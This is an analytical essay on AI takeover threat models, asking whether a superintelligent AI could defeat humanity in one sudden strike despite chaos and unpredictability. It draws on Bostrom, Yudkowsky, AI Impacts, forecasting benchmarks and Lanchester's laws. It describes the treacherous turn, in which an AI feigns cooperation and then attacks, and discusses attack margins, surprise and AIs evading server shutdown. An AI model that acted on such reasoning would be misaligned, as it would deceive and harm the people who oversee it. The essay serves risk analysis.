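# Whether a superintelligent strike could be robust without precise prediction

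## What would it mean for a strike to succeed without precise prediction?

Some researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence think that a capable enough AI could defeat humanity in one sudden attack. Critics raise the predictability objection, that the world is too unpredictable for this because a plan against eight billion people will run into surprises, however intelligent the planner. Defenders reply that the attacker would not have to foresee the details, just as a chess master can count on beating a beginner without knowing which moves the beginner will make. Much of the disagreement comes from people using a few words loosely.

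A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on rivalry between states, uses a similar definition but notes that there is no agreed one. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to end in human extinction, uses a stricter definition. It requires an AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including military ones. If military superiority is part of the definition, a superintelligence wins wars by definition, and the only open question is whether anyone will build one. The cognitive definition leaves open whether thinking better is enough to win.

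A strike is a single concentrated attempt to kill, disarm or disable everyone who could resist, before they can respond. A decisive strategic advantage is a position strong enough to take control of the world despite all opposition. The term became established in the debate through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A participant in an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), gave the definition from page 78 as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that such an advantage is relative to its time, since technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also warns that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction.

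The idea of a sudden strike also comes from Bostrom's book. In the passage that *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints, an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough. Bostrom named this the treacherous turn. He adds that if the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail. This is true by definition, so it gives no reason to think that an AI could gain such an advantage or could tell that it had one.

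In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". He also argued that humans must get a dangerous AI's goals right on the "first critical try", because a mistake that kills everyone allows no second attempt. An attacking AI would be in a similar position, since it too would be doing something for the first time, against people who would try to deny it a second attempt.

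The attacker could be people using an AI rather than an AI acting for itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three views. On the "dominance" view, whoever builds superintelligence first could neutralise every rival's defences using few resources and at little risk. On the "extinction" view, humans lose control of superintelligence, suddenly or by degrees. On the "replacement" view, AI takes over much human work but never gives anyone such military superiority. So a person can reject the sudden strike and still expect a slower takeover. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that AI could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, but also the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and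 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

### Where unpredictability comes from

A planner can fail to foresee something because the system is chaotic, because the planner lacks a fact, or because the outcome depends on how someone else decides to respond. Extra intelligence helps in all three cases, but by very different amounts.

Chaos is the growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state until nobody can forecast its later state. The system can be fully deterministic, with no chance in it anywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the usual mathematical mark: two states that begin a small distance $\delta$ apart end up, after time $t$, about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ apart, where $\lambda$ is a positive number that measures how fast the system pulls neighbours away from each other. Suppose a forecast is useless once the error reaches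 some size $\Delta$. Then the forecast lasts for about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Better measurement helps even a clever planner only a little, because the forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of precision. The logistic map, a standard toy example, shows this. With its parameter set to 4, the map repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$, and errors roughly double at each step on average. Someone who knows the starting number to one part in a million can forecast about 20 steps ahead. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a billion, extends the forecast to only about 30 steps.

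But the same toy system also shows why chaos alone cannot settle the argument. The value of $x$ never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so a plan that requires only that $x$ stay below 1.5 needs no forecast at all. Chaos prevents precise prediction, meaning the forecasting of particular events or responses, but broad outcomes can still be reliably predictable. Whether a strike depends on particulars or on broad outcomes has to be worked out case by case.

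An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* shows how the other two sources of unpredictability differ. You want to cross a river that has three bridges. One is safe. Rocks fall on another, and after watching it for a while you put the chance of death there at 10%. Cobras live on the third, where the chance is 20%. Watching gives you the information you lacked, because neither rocks nor cobras change their behavior to mislead an observer, so you take the safe bridge and survive.

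Now suppose you are a fugitive, and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank. She will kill you if and only if she has picked the bridge you cross. She will expect you to take the safe bridge, so perhaps you should risk the rocks, but she can follow that reasoning too, and so on without end. More facts about the bridges don't help, because you need to know which one she has picked, and that depends on what she thinks you will do.

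The fugitive can avoid having to predict the pursuer by choosing a bridge at random, with a chance of about 30% for the safe bridge, 33% for the rocks and 37% for the cobras. The fugitive then survives about 60% of the time whichever bridge she picks. Without a pursuer, the fugitive could have survived for certain, but no strategy guarantees better than 60% against a pursuer who also randomises well. Being smarter than the pursuer improves these odds only if she is predictable, as real people often are. The fugitive also still needs to know how many bridges there are, how dangerous each one is, and that the pursuer came alone.

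### Chance and model error

"She came alone" is a different sort of assumption from "rocks kill one crosser in ten". The 10% describes chance within a correct model of the situation. A planner who has the right model and knows the odds can deal with bad luck by choosing a safer option or leaving more room for it. Model error is a mistake in the model itself, such as missing a second pursuer or a rotten plank in a bridge that nobody thought to inspect. A fugitive with a wrong model still computes a survival chance of 60%, and can't tell from the calculation that the number is false.

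Philosophers of science still disagree about how much damage a small model error does. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue that chaos alone is manageable, because a forecaster with a perfect model can issue probabilities instead of single predictions. But if the model is nonlinear (its outputs don't change in proportion to its inputs) and its structure is even slightly wrong, they think those probabilities are no longer a sound guide to decisions. Eric Winsberg and various co-authors have rejected this in at least four publications, by the count in Frigg and Smith's *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), which defends the original claim. No one in the dispute doubts that better inputs don't guarantee better forecasts in such systems. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, slightly more accurate data or a slightly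 more realistic model can move a nonlinear model's output further from the truth. A critic who concludes from this that better data or models bring no improvement is claiming too much.

For a strike, model error is the more worrying of the two. An attacker can plan around a known 5% chance of failure, but it can't estimate the risk from a defence that its model leaves out.

### Robust is not the same as overdetermined

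A plan's success can be "robust" without being "overdetermined", and vice versa, but people who defend the strike scenario tend to use the two words as if they meant the same thing.

A plan is robust if it succeeds across the whole range of conditions that the planner cannot predict. An outcome is overdetermined if it has several separate causes, each enough to bring it about alone.

Suppose you must wake at six for a train, so you set two electric alarm clocks, both plugged into the wall, and both go off. Either would have woken you, so your waking was overdetermined. It wasn't robust, because a power cut in the night would have silenced both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or surprise defeats several supposedly separate means at once. If you had instead set a single loud wind-up clock, your waking would have been robust across the conditions you were unsure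 about, because the clock rings whatever happens to the electricity supply. But your waking would not have been overdetermined, since without that clock you would have slept on.

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation makes the difference between robustness and overdetermination exact. In his standard case, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. The case involves two conditionals: if the rock hits, the bottle breaks; and if the rock had not hit, the bottle would not have broken. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) calls a causal claim insensitive to the extent that it would still hold if the surroundings changed, and gives most weight to the first conditional. Suzy's throw is robust in this sense because the rock would still have shattered the bottle a minute later, ten feet to the right, or in somewhat different weather. Overdetermination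 makes the second conditional false, because with a second thrower the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had missed.

Both ideas depend on how one describes things. A plan is robust only to some range of conditions, and a planner with a faulty model may have drawn that range too narrowly. Whether an outcome is overdetermined can depend on how finely one describes it. *What Causally Insensitive Events Tell us About Overdetermination* (2014) argues that some events do not vary with the number of their causes. The paper uses this to reject, as a general claim, the view that when two rocks hit a window, both are necessary because one alone would have broken it slightly differently. The fine description hardly matters to an attacker, which wants the window broken and doesn't care about the pattern of the shards. Defenders of the scenario can therefore easily give up precise prediction,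 because they are committed only to the coarse outcome.

### How complete does the strike have to be?

The difficulty of a strike depends greatly on which coarse outcome it aims for. Disabling one organisation means reaching a limited number of people and machines, and the strike may still succeed if it misses a few of them.

Disarming every state is another matter, since one state that keeps its weapons can retaliate. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an attacker had a 99% chance of disarming each, and the nine attempts were independent, it would disarm all nine 91% of the time. At 90% each, the figure drops to 39%. (Independence is an assumption made to keep the sum simple. Real failures could well come in clusters, or not.)

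Leaving no survivors is harder still. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that something that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attack would have to miss fewer than one person in two million. Vermeer's team concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction.

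This point is sound against one version of the scenario, Yudkowsky's "same second", but weaker against the others. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied to RAND that once humans have lost control, there is no hurry. A strike would then only need to end effective resistance, and 800,000 scattered survivors may be unable to offer any. The reply seems right, provided that control lasts once gained.

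Whether a strike succeeds also depends on what the attacker wants afterwards, because it might still need people. An AI with long-term aims would have to defeat humanity and still have power and working machines. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because humans run the power grid and make the chips, which wear out in roughly five to seven years. Capable robots would loosen this constraint, but AI Impacts doubts that an AI could be sure of running the whole supply chain without first testing the skills involved, and such tests would be easier for humans to notice.

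### Four replies

In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the companion site for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede much of the predictability objection. They grant that any particular story about the future becomes very unlikely after only a few choices, but maintain that the outcome can still be more predictable than the pathway because many paths lead to the same outcome. That's possible, and the fugitive's 60% is a small example. The dispute is over whether it holds for a strike on humanity, and defenders have offered four reasons to think it might.

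1. The attacker could have an overwhelming margin, so that its expected advantage exceeds what it needs by far more than any likely surprise could take away.
2. It could attack in many ways at once. If any one of them would be enough, most can fail.
3. It could correct itself as it goes. Engineers distinguish open-loop execution, which means carrying out a fixed plan, from closed-loop execution, which means watching the results and adjusting during the action. MIRI gives the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program: put an obstacle in the way of its plan and it immediately changes the plan.
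4. It could use weapons that work whatever the details, so that the victims' particular choices make little difference to the result.

Each of these would spare the attacker some predictions, just as the fugitive who crosses at random doesn't have to guess where the pursuer is. But the fugitive still has to be right about how many pursuers there are. So for each reply, we need to find out which predictions it removes and which it still needs.

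## Why might unpredictability defeat even a superintelligence?

The four replies need to prove more when the objection is stronger. The weak form is that the future is uncertain, but that is true of every plan, and plenty of plans have succeeded. In the serious versions, an attacker would need to know things that no amount of intelligence can supply.

### Chaos on a pinball table

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the clearest worked example. It simplifies the table to three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has radius $R$, and the narrowest gap between any two is $L$. The ball rolls without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

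Suppose the player's aim is off to one side by a tiny distance $d_0$. The ball then meets the curved edge of the first disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least $d_0/R$, and the bounce doubles it, just as turning a mirror by one degree swings the reflected beam by two. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, its path is at least $2Ld_0/R$ away from the intended one. Each further bounce multiplies the error again, so after $N$ bounces

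$$d_N \geq \left(\frac{2L}{R}\right)^N d_0.$$

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce. An initial error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than a disk's radius, so the player no longer knows whether the ball will hit or miss the next disk.

As with the logistic map, extra precision helps very little. Improving the aim from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a million times finer, adds only about nine bounces. Quantum mechanics then prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might do better than people at eight bounces, but no intelligence can get much past twelve.

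*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) is part of a wider case, made for AI Impacts, that chaos limits forecasting at any level of intelligence. It argues that a task can leave little room above human ability for two opposite reasons. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that people already play it perfectly, while some forecasting is so hard that a superintelligence would be bad at it too. Chess leaves a great deal of room above human ability, which makes it a convenient example for defenders of the strike scenario. Weather forecasting leaves much less, since simulations of the atmosphere are useful for only about ten days, after which they do worse than a guess from historical averages.

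Heninger and Johnson agree that in fairly simple chaotic systems, broad outcomes stay predictable even when particulars don't. But they note that some chaos is non-stationary, so the averages themselves drift unpredictably, and some is multistable, so the system can settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. In such cases even the statistics may be unpredictable. Nobody has shown that a society under sudden attack behaves like this, but it seems at least as likely to do so as to behave like the logistic map.

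An attacker would especially like to predict human brains. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with errors that typically grow on a timescale of less than a second. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics permits would stop matching the original after about a second. If so, an AI couldn't manipulate someone by simulating them, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked. Ordinary persuasion would still be possible, because it relies on rules of thumb about people in general. A good deal of human behavior is also predictable, such as most office workers turning up on Monday. How much of what people do depends on the chaotic parts of the brain is an open question, as the paper also says.

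### Fewer returns from looking further ahead

Greater intelligence may also give a planner less of an advantage over long periods, as the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). Over short periods, they argued, a sophisticated forecaster beats simple rules by a wide margin. Further ahead, uncertainty grows until no one can do better than a rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. They therefore expect AI to have its largest advantage in work that someone can check on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, and a much smaller one in leading a company or a country. They were considering a contest between an AI with long-term plans and humans with short-term AI tools.

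Their evidence includes cognitive test scores of Swedish men, taken from army entrance examinations and sorted by later occupation.

| Occupation | Score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
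| Parliamentarians | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that politicians and chief executives make the decisions with the longest horizons or the most people involved, yet score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and economists, while generally earning more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

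The table can't support that much. AI Impacts pointed out that chaos reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence but need not lower the skill required for the best possible performance, since it is hard to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. If chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, companies will accept somewhat less intelligence to get them, which would produce the same scores. The table also shows that chief executives of larger firms score higher, which fits the theory badly because they have more people to deal with. Finally, the table compares only humans, so it provides little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

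AI Impacts shares the worry about chaos but still thinks humans with narrow AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence. In its view, Barak and Edelman showed that the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero. That seems right. It is also unclear how far their argument about long horizons applies to a strike, which would be over quickly. The preparation would take a long time, and in their examples it could mean founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without anyone noticing.

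Barak and Edelman saw little or no evidence in 2022 that AI had any special talent for elaborate strategy. There is now some evidence about one part of strategy, judging which ventures will succeed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models to compare every pair of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and predict which would raise more. They put the same question to 346 managers and had three MBA-trained investors rank the projects. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, against 0.04 to 0.45 for the humans, which means that the model put about 79% of the pairs in the right order and the best human about 60%. Combining humans with AI did no better than the best model alone. This counts against the idea that business judgment is too messy for AI to have an edge. But a Kickstarter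 campaign is over within a couple of months, and ranking other people's projects is much easier than steering one's own through years of opposition.

### What thinking cannot replace

Other critics argue that every plan for taking over the world would contain at least one step that the planner has to find by trial and error, because calculating it, though possible in principle, would take more time or memory than anyone could ever have. The standard example comes from quantum mechanics. Recording the state of $N$ particles on a grid with 100 points in each of the three directions of space takes $100^{3N}$, or $10^{6N}$, numbers. One molecule of methane has five nuclei and ten electrons, so an exact record would take $10^{90}$ numbers, while the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Chemists use approximations instead, and these often work very well, but more computing power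 doesn't guarantee that an approximation will keep getting better.

A planner can also have a lot of data and still lack the information it needs. A few seconds of video of a falling apple don't reveal that all masses attract one another, because the apple's pull on its surroundings is far too weak for the camera to detect. Similarly, no one can reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a log of their chats. In such cases the planner has to gather more information. Experiments take time and can mislead, and people may notice them, which matters most for plans that involve new kinds of weapon.

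A good enough prediction may be possible even when exact calculation is impossible. AI systems predict the shapes of many proteins without solving the quantum equations, because they learned from shapes that scientists had already measured. This example supports both sides of the debate, since the predictions made many experiments unnecessary but depended on decades of earlier ones.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a related argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's own premises. In their book they say that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so nobody understands what is inside, and they compare this with evolution. Run evolution again and you might not get peacocks with huge tails, because "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and could then design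 living things to order. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee replies that living things are just the sort of system that nobody will ever fully understand or control, and that wars, elections and cultures are too. Intelligence suggests better experiments, but someone still has to run them. (He adds that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than any government.)

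Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer. They argue that predicting which animal will evolve next is a different problem from working out how an existing animal functions, and that a designer can stick to designs it understands. This works less well for war, because a general who chooses a simple plan still can't control how complex the enemy is, and the enemy has every reason to do something the plan left out.

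### Does the objection prove too much?

The most common reply to the argument from chaos is that it would also show that humans can't plan. The argument is that planning requires prediction, chaotic systems are everywhere, and nobody can predict a chaotic system for long, so a superintelligence cannot plan its way to victory. The same reasoning would show that people could not have travelled to the moon or survived an Antarctic winter. People managed both because enough of the world is regular. Concluding that chaos keeps humans safe requires the further premise that humans have already found nearly all of the useful regularities, so that a superintelligence would have only chaos left to predict. No one has shown this, and anyone who expects science to keep progressing has reason to doubt it.

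The reply is strong against the argument from chaos in general but weaker against the argument from opponents, because its examples, the moon and Antarctica, involved no opponent trying to stop the effort.

The pinball example is itself disputed, though Heninger anticipated the objection. He says good players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flipper. They avoid the disks, where the motion is chaotic, and score where it is predictable. He takes this as support for his view that chaos limits skill, because if you can't predict what will happen, you "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform ...".

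His critics think skilled play refutes his argument. The twelve-bounce limit applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't affect a player who never lets the ball near the disks. Expert players can keep a ball going for so long that their own tiredness becomes the main limit. On this view the calculation is correct but irrelevant, and would still be irrelevant if the limit were 120 bounces. The critics add that a player could cheat by opening the cabinet or using a magnet, and that a fast enough controller can manage with poor forecasts by nudging the ball as it moves.

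The critics are right about pinball. Heninger's arithmetic limits forecasting, but he gives no reason to think that it keeps scores low. His example does show that the player needs somewhere safe to send the ball. Pinball designers build ramps that return it to the flipper, but a world full of people who want to survive may not offer an attacker anything similar. Some ramps also release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger suspects that designers do this to make the game chaotic again for experts. Human defenders could also add unpredictability on purpose. Like the fugitive at the bridges facing a pursuer who chose at random, an attacker couldn't outthink defenders who moved their forces by lottery, although it might still overpower them.

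A good planner also avoids unpredictable steps when it chooses the plan. If one of two routes to the same end depends on the weather in three weeks' time, it takes the other and never needs to forecast the weather. Suppose a plan has 50 steps that must all go right, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The whole plan works about 8% of the time, while a plan with only three such steps works about 86% of the time. To give the longer plan a 50% chance, the planner would have to raise each step's chance of success to about 98.6%. Finding a shorter plan is usually easier, and intelligence helps with that.

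The objection from unpredictability does rule out one kind of plan. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI in a sealed box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories able to kill everybody. No intelligence could plan that, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. But AI Impacts notes that few people's worries rest on such a story. The objection doesn't apply to a plan with a few steps, each of which works under a wide range of conditions. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay commented that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, while the sceptic has to rule out all of them. That is true, but failing to rule out a strategy doesn't show that it exists, so a defender of the scenario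 still has to give some reason to think that such a plan is available against people who fight back.

### How well AI forecasts now

Part of the dispute can be tested. If human experts already predict world events about as well as anyone could, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

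AI was clearly behind the best human forecasters when the Forecasting Research Institute published *How well can large language models predict the future?* The institute's test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The best model scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would match them in late 2026.

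It did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

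Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter, but its rebuttal, *Not So Fast*, makes some good points. The human scores come from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. Few of the questions resemble the novel geopolitical problems that governments ask about. The AI systems may also be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices that the testers had shown it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that had demonstrably beaten the market price it was given, after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't demonstrably beaten it either, though they and one Cassi system came closest. This could mean the market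 price is near the limit of what anyone can know, or that the test has too few questions to detect a small edge.

Live competitions avoid the problem of old human scores. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. The humans led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 points in spring 2026, and by 0.26 points in the summer 2026 round (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer gap more than nine times in ten. However, humans took the top four individual places.

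That summer, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and AI, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his view of a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard he published also shows AI systems in first, fourth and fifth place near the end of the contest.

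Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore narrowly survived so far. AI now matches trained humans across mixed sets of questions, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms them on geopolitics. It isn't yet clear whether AI has reached a ceiling near human level or is on its way past it. The AI team's score barely moved between spring and summer, which is consistent with a ceiling, but the change was too small to distinguish from noise. If AI systems still only match the professionals after another year or two of rapid progress in other fields, the critics will have much better evidence than the Swedish army scores.

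Even a clear AI lead on these questions wouldn't settle what an attacker could foresee. An attacker must know what will happen if it acts, and almost none of the questions involve an intervention by the forecaster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but reports that it did significantly worse on conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

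Unprecedented events are hard for anyone to forecast. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it has since done so. A strike on humanity would be at least as unprecedented, and a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well it would predict the outcome of a strike.

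The institute is now studying forecasts of cause and effect with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each result follows. An attacker could practise on simulations in the same way, but it would learn how people respond to a real strike only by carrying one out.

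## Can a large enough advantage make the details irrelevant?

A planner who can't rehearse an event can still leave so much room for error that the errors don't matter. Engineers don't know how heavy the traffic on a bridge will get, so they routinely build it to carry several times the heaviest load they expect. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would likewise overengineer its technology to work "regardless of any lingering uncertainty" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

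The usual illustration is chess. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that you couldn't predict Stockfish 17's moves, since you would have to play at least as well as it does, but says you could easily predict that it would beat you. It infers that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to foresee what it will do and the easier it is to foresee that it will achieve its goals. Both can be true because the rules of chess determine what follows from every move, but nobody can see all of it. When a better player's move surprises you, you probably missed something in the position.

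This is right about observers, but an attacker is in the position of the player. Stockfish wins by searching possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies. On the best hardware it searches over 500 million positions a second, according to its developers. The observer can skip this prediction only because the program does it. The program also has a perfect model of the game, as Lee points out in his essay for Understanding AI. Both players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough to look many moves ahead, advantages that generals don't have.

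Another reason for the observer's confidence is that Stockfish and similar programs have beaten people for decades. There is no such record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Anyone equally sure who would win that conflict is assuming that skill would decide it as much as it decides chess, which is the point in dispute.

### How much room is enough?

A simple model shows what a margin can do. Suppose a single number measures the attacker's advantage, and the attacker wins if that number exceeds some required level. The attacker expects to exceed it by a margin $m$. Its uncertainty follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

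$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point $z$ standard deviations above its centre. A margin of one standard deviation gives an 84% chance of winning, two give 97.7%, and three give 99.9%.

The chance of failure depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $\sigma$, so an attacker can make up for poor forecasts with strength. Even if $\sigma$ is large because the world is hard to predict, the chance of failure falls quickly toward zero as $m$ grows. This is the best argument for the margin reply, and it means the predictability objection must show more than that $\sigma$ is large.

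The attacker does have to be right about $\sigma$, however. If the true uncertainty is twice the estimate, a margin of three standard deviations is really 1.5, and the chance of winning falls to 93%. That may not sound like much of a fall, but the chance of failure has gone from about one in 740 to one in 15. (Finding out the true margin is a problem in itself, because the obvious test is to attack.)

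Assuming a bell curve also favors the attacker, because it makes extreme surprises very rare. For a distribution of any shape, Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of falling $k$ or more standard deviations below the average to $1/(1+k^2)$. A margin of three standard deviations therefore guarantees only a 90% chance of winning. To guarantee 99.9%, the attacker would need a margin of nearly 32 standard deviations. Real uncertainties are rarely as bad as this worst case, but nobody knows the shape of the distribution here.

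### Outnumbered ten to one

Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted by Kraus, compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military". If an AI had a comparable advantage, few people would expect humanity to win. But a modern military's advantage depends on two centuries of industrial development. Lee also rejects the chess analogy because chess players start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start at a material disadvantage.

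The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much quality it takes to make up for numbers. Suppose $A$ attackers are in a gunfight with $B$ defenders. Each attacker puts $\alpha$ defenders out of action per minute, and each defender puts $\beta$ attackers out of action. Then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\alpha A, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -\beta B,$$

and it follows that the quantity $\alpha A^2 - \beta B^2$ stays constant throughout the fight. The attackers win if it is positive at the start.

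Under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters a hundred times as effective to be evenly matched, because extra fighters both add to their own side's fire and spread the enemy's fire over more targets. When fighters pair off in single combat, or fire into an area without seeing their targets, extra numbers bring only one of these benefits. The linear law then applies, and fighters need to be only ten times as effective.

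The square law has a sharp threshold. If the outnumbered side's fighters are 400 times as effective, it wins with 87% of its force intact. At 120 times, it wins with 41% intact. At 90 times, it loses everyone, and the defenders keep almost a third of their force. The margin reply is therefore right that an attacker far above the threshold can be badly wrong about its own strength and still win. But near the threshold, an error of a quarter, such as expecting 120 times and getting 90, turns a win into a loss.

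A sudden strike aims to put defenders out of action before they can fire. If it disables nine in ten, an attacker that was outnumbered ten to one faces equal numbers and needs only equal effectiveness, rather than a hundredfold advantage. Even without surprise, an attacker that could fight ten equal groups one after another would need only a tenfold advantage. Under the square law, surprise and division reduce the required advantage so much that an attacker would have every reason to rely on them. But they depend on knowing where the defenders are and stopping them from helping one another, so the attacker again needs some of the predictions that a large advantage was supposed to make unnecessary.

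Records of real battles fit neither law neatly. The laws do show that Lee's material disadvantage could be very expensive to overcome. Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length on AI risk, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that the disadvantage needn't last, even if each AI is no smarter than a skilled person. Once a company has trained such a system, it can run many copies. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second. If the company then spends as much computation on running copies as it spent on training, it gets

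$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

of work, or about 300 million copies working for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the American armed forces, reserves included. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow to billions.

It isn't obvious how to put these copies into Lanchester's equations, because Lanchester counted fighters who could shoot, and each of Karnofsky's copies is like a person working remotely from a computer. The copies matter in a fight only so far as they control machines or people that can act physically. Comparing their numbers with ours is therefore misleading, whichever humans we count. They greatly outnumber the world's soldiers, but eight billion people outnumber them about 27 to one, and they would need to be some 700 times as effective to make up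 for that. Humans could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to be safe from it.

His more important claim is that people will close the material gap themselves. He expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and to connect them to the whole economy, perhaps including robots and weapons. If so, Lee is right about an AI that people catch early in one data centre, but much less so about AIs that have spent years running parts of the economy.

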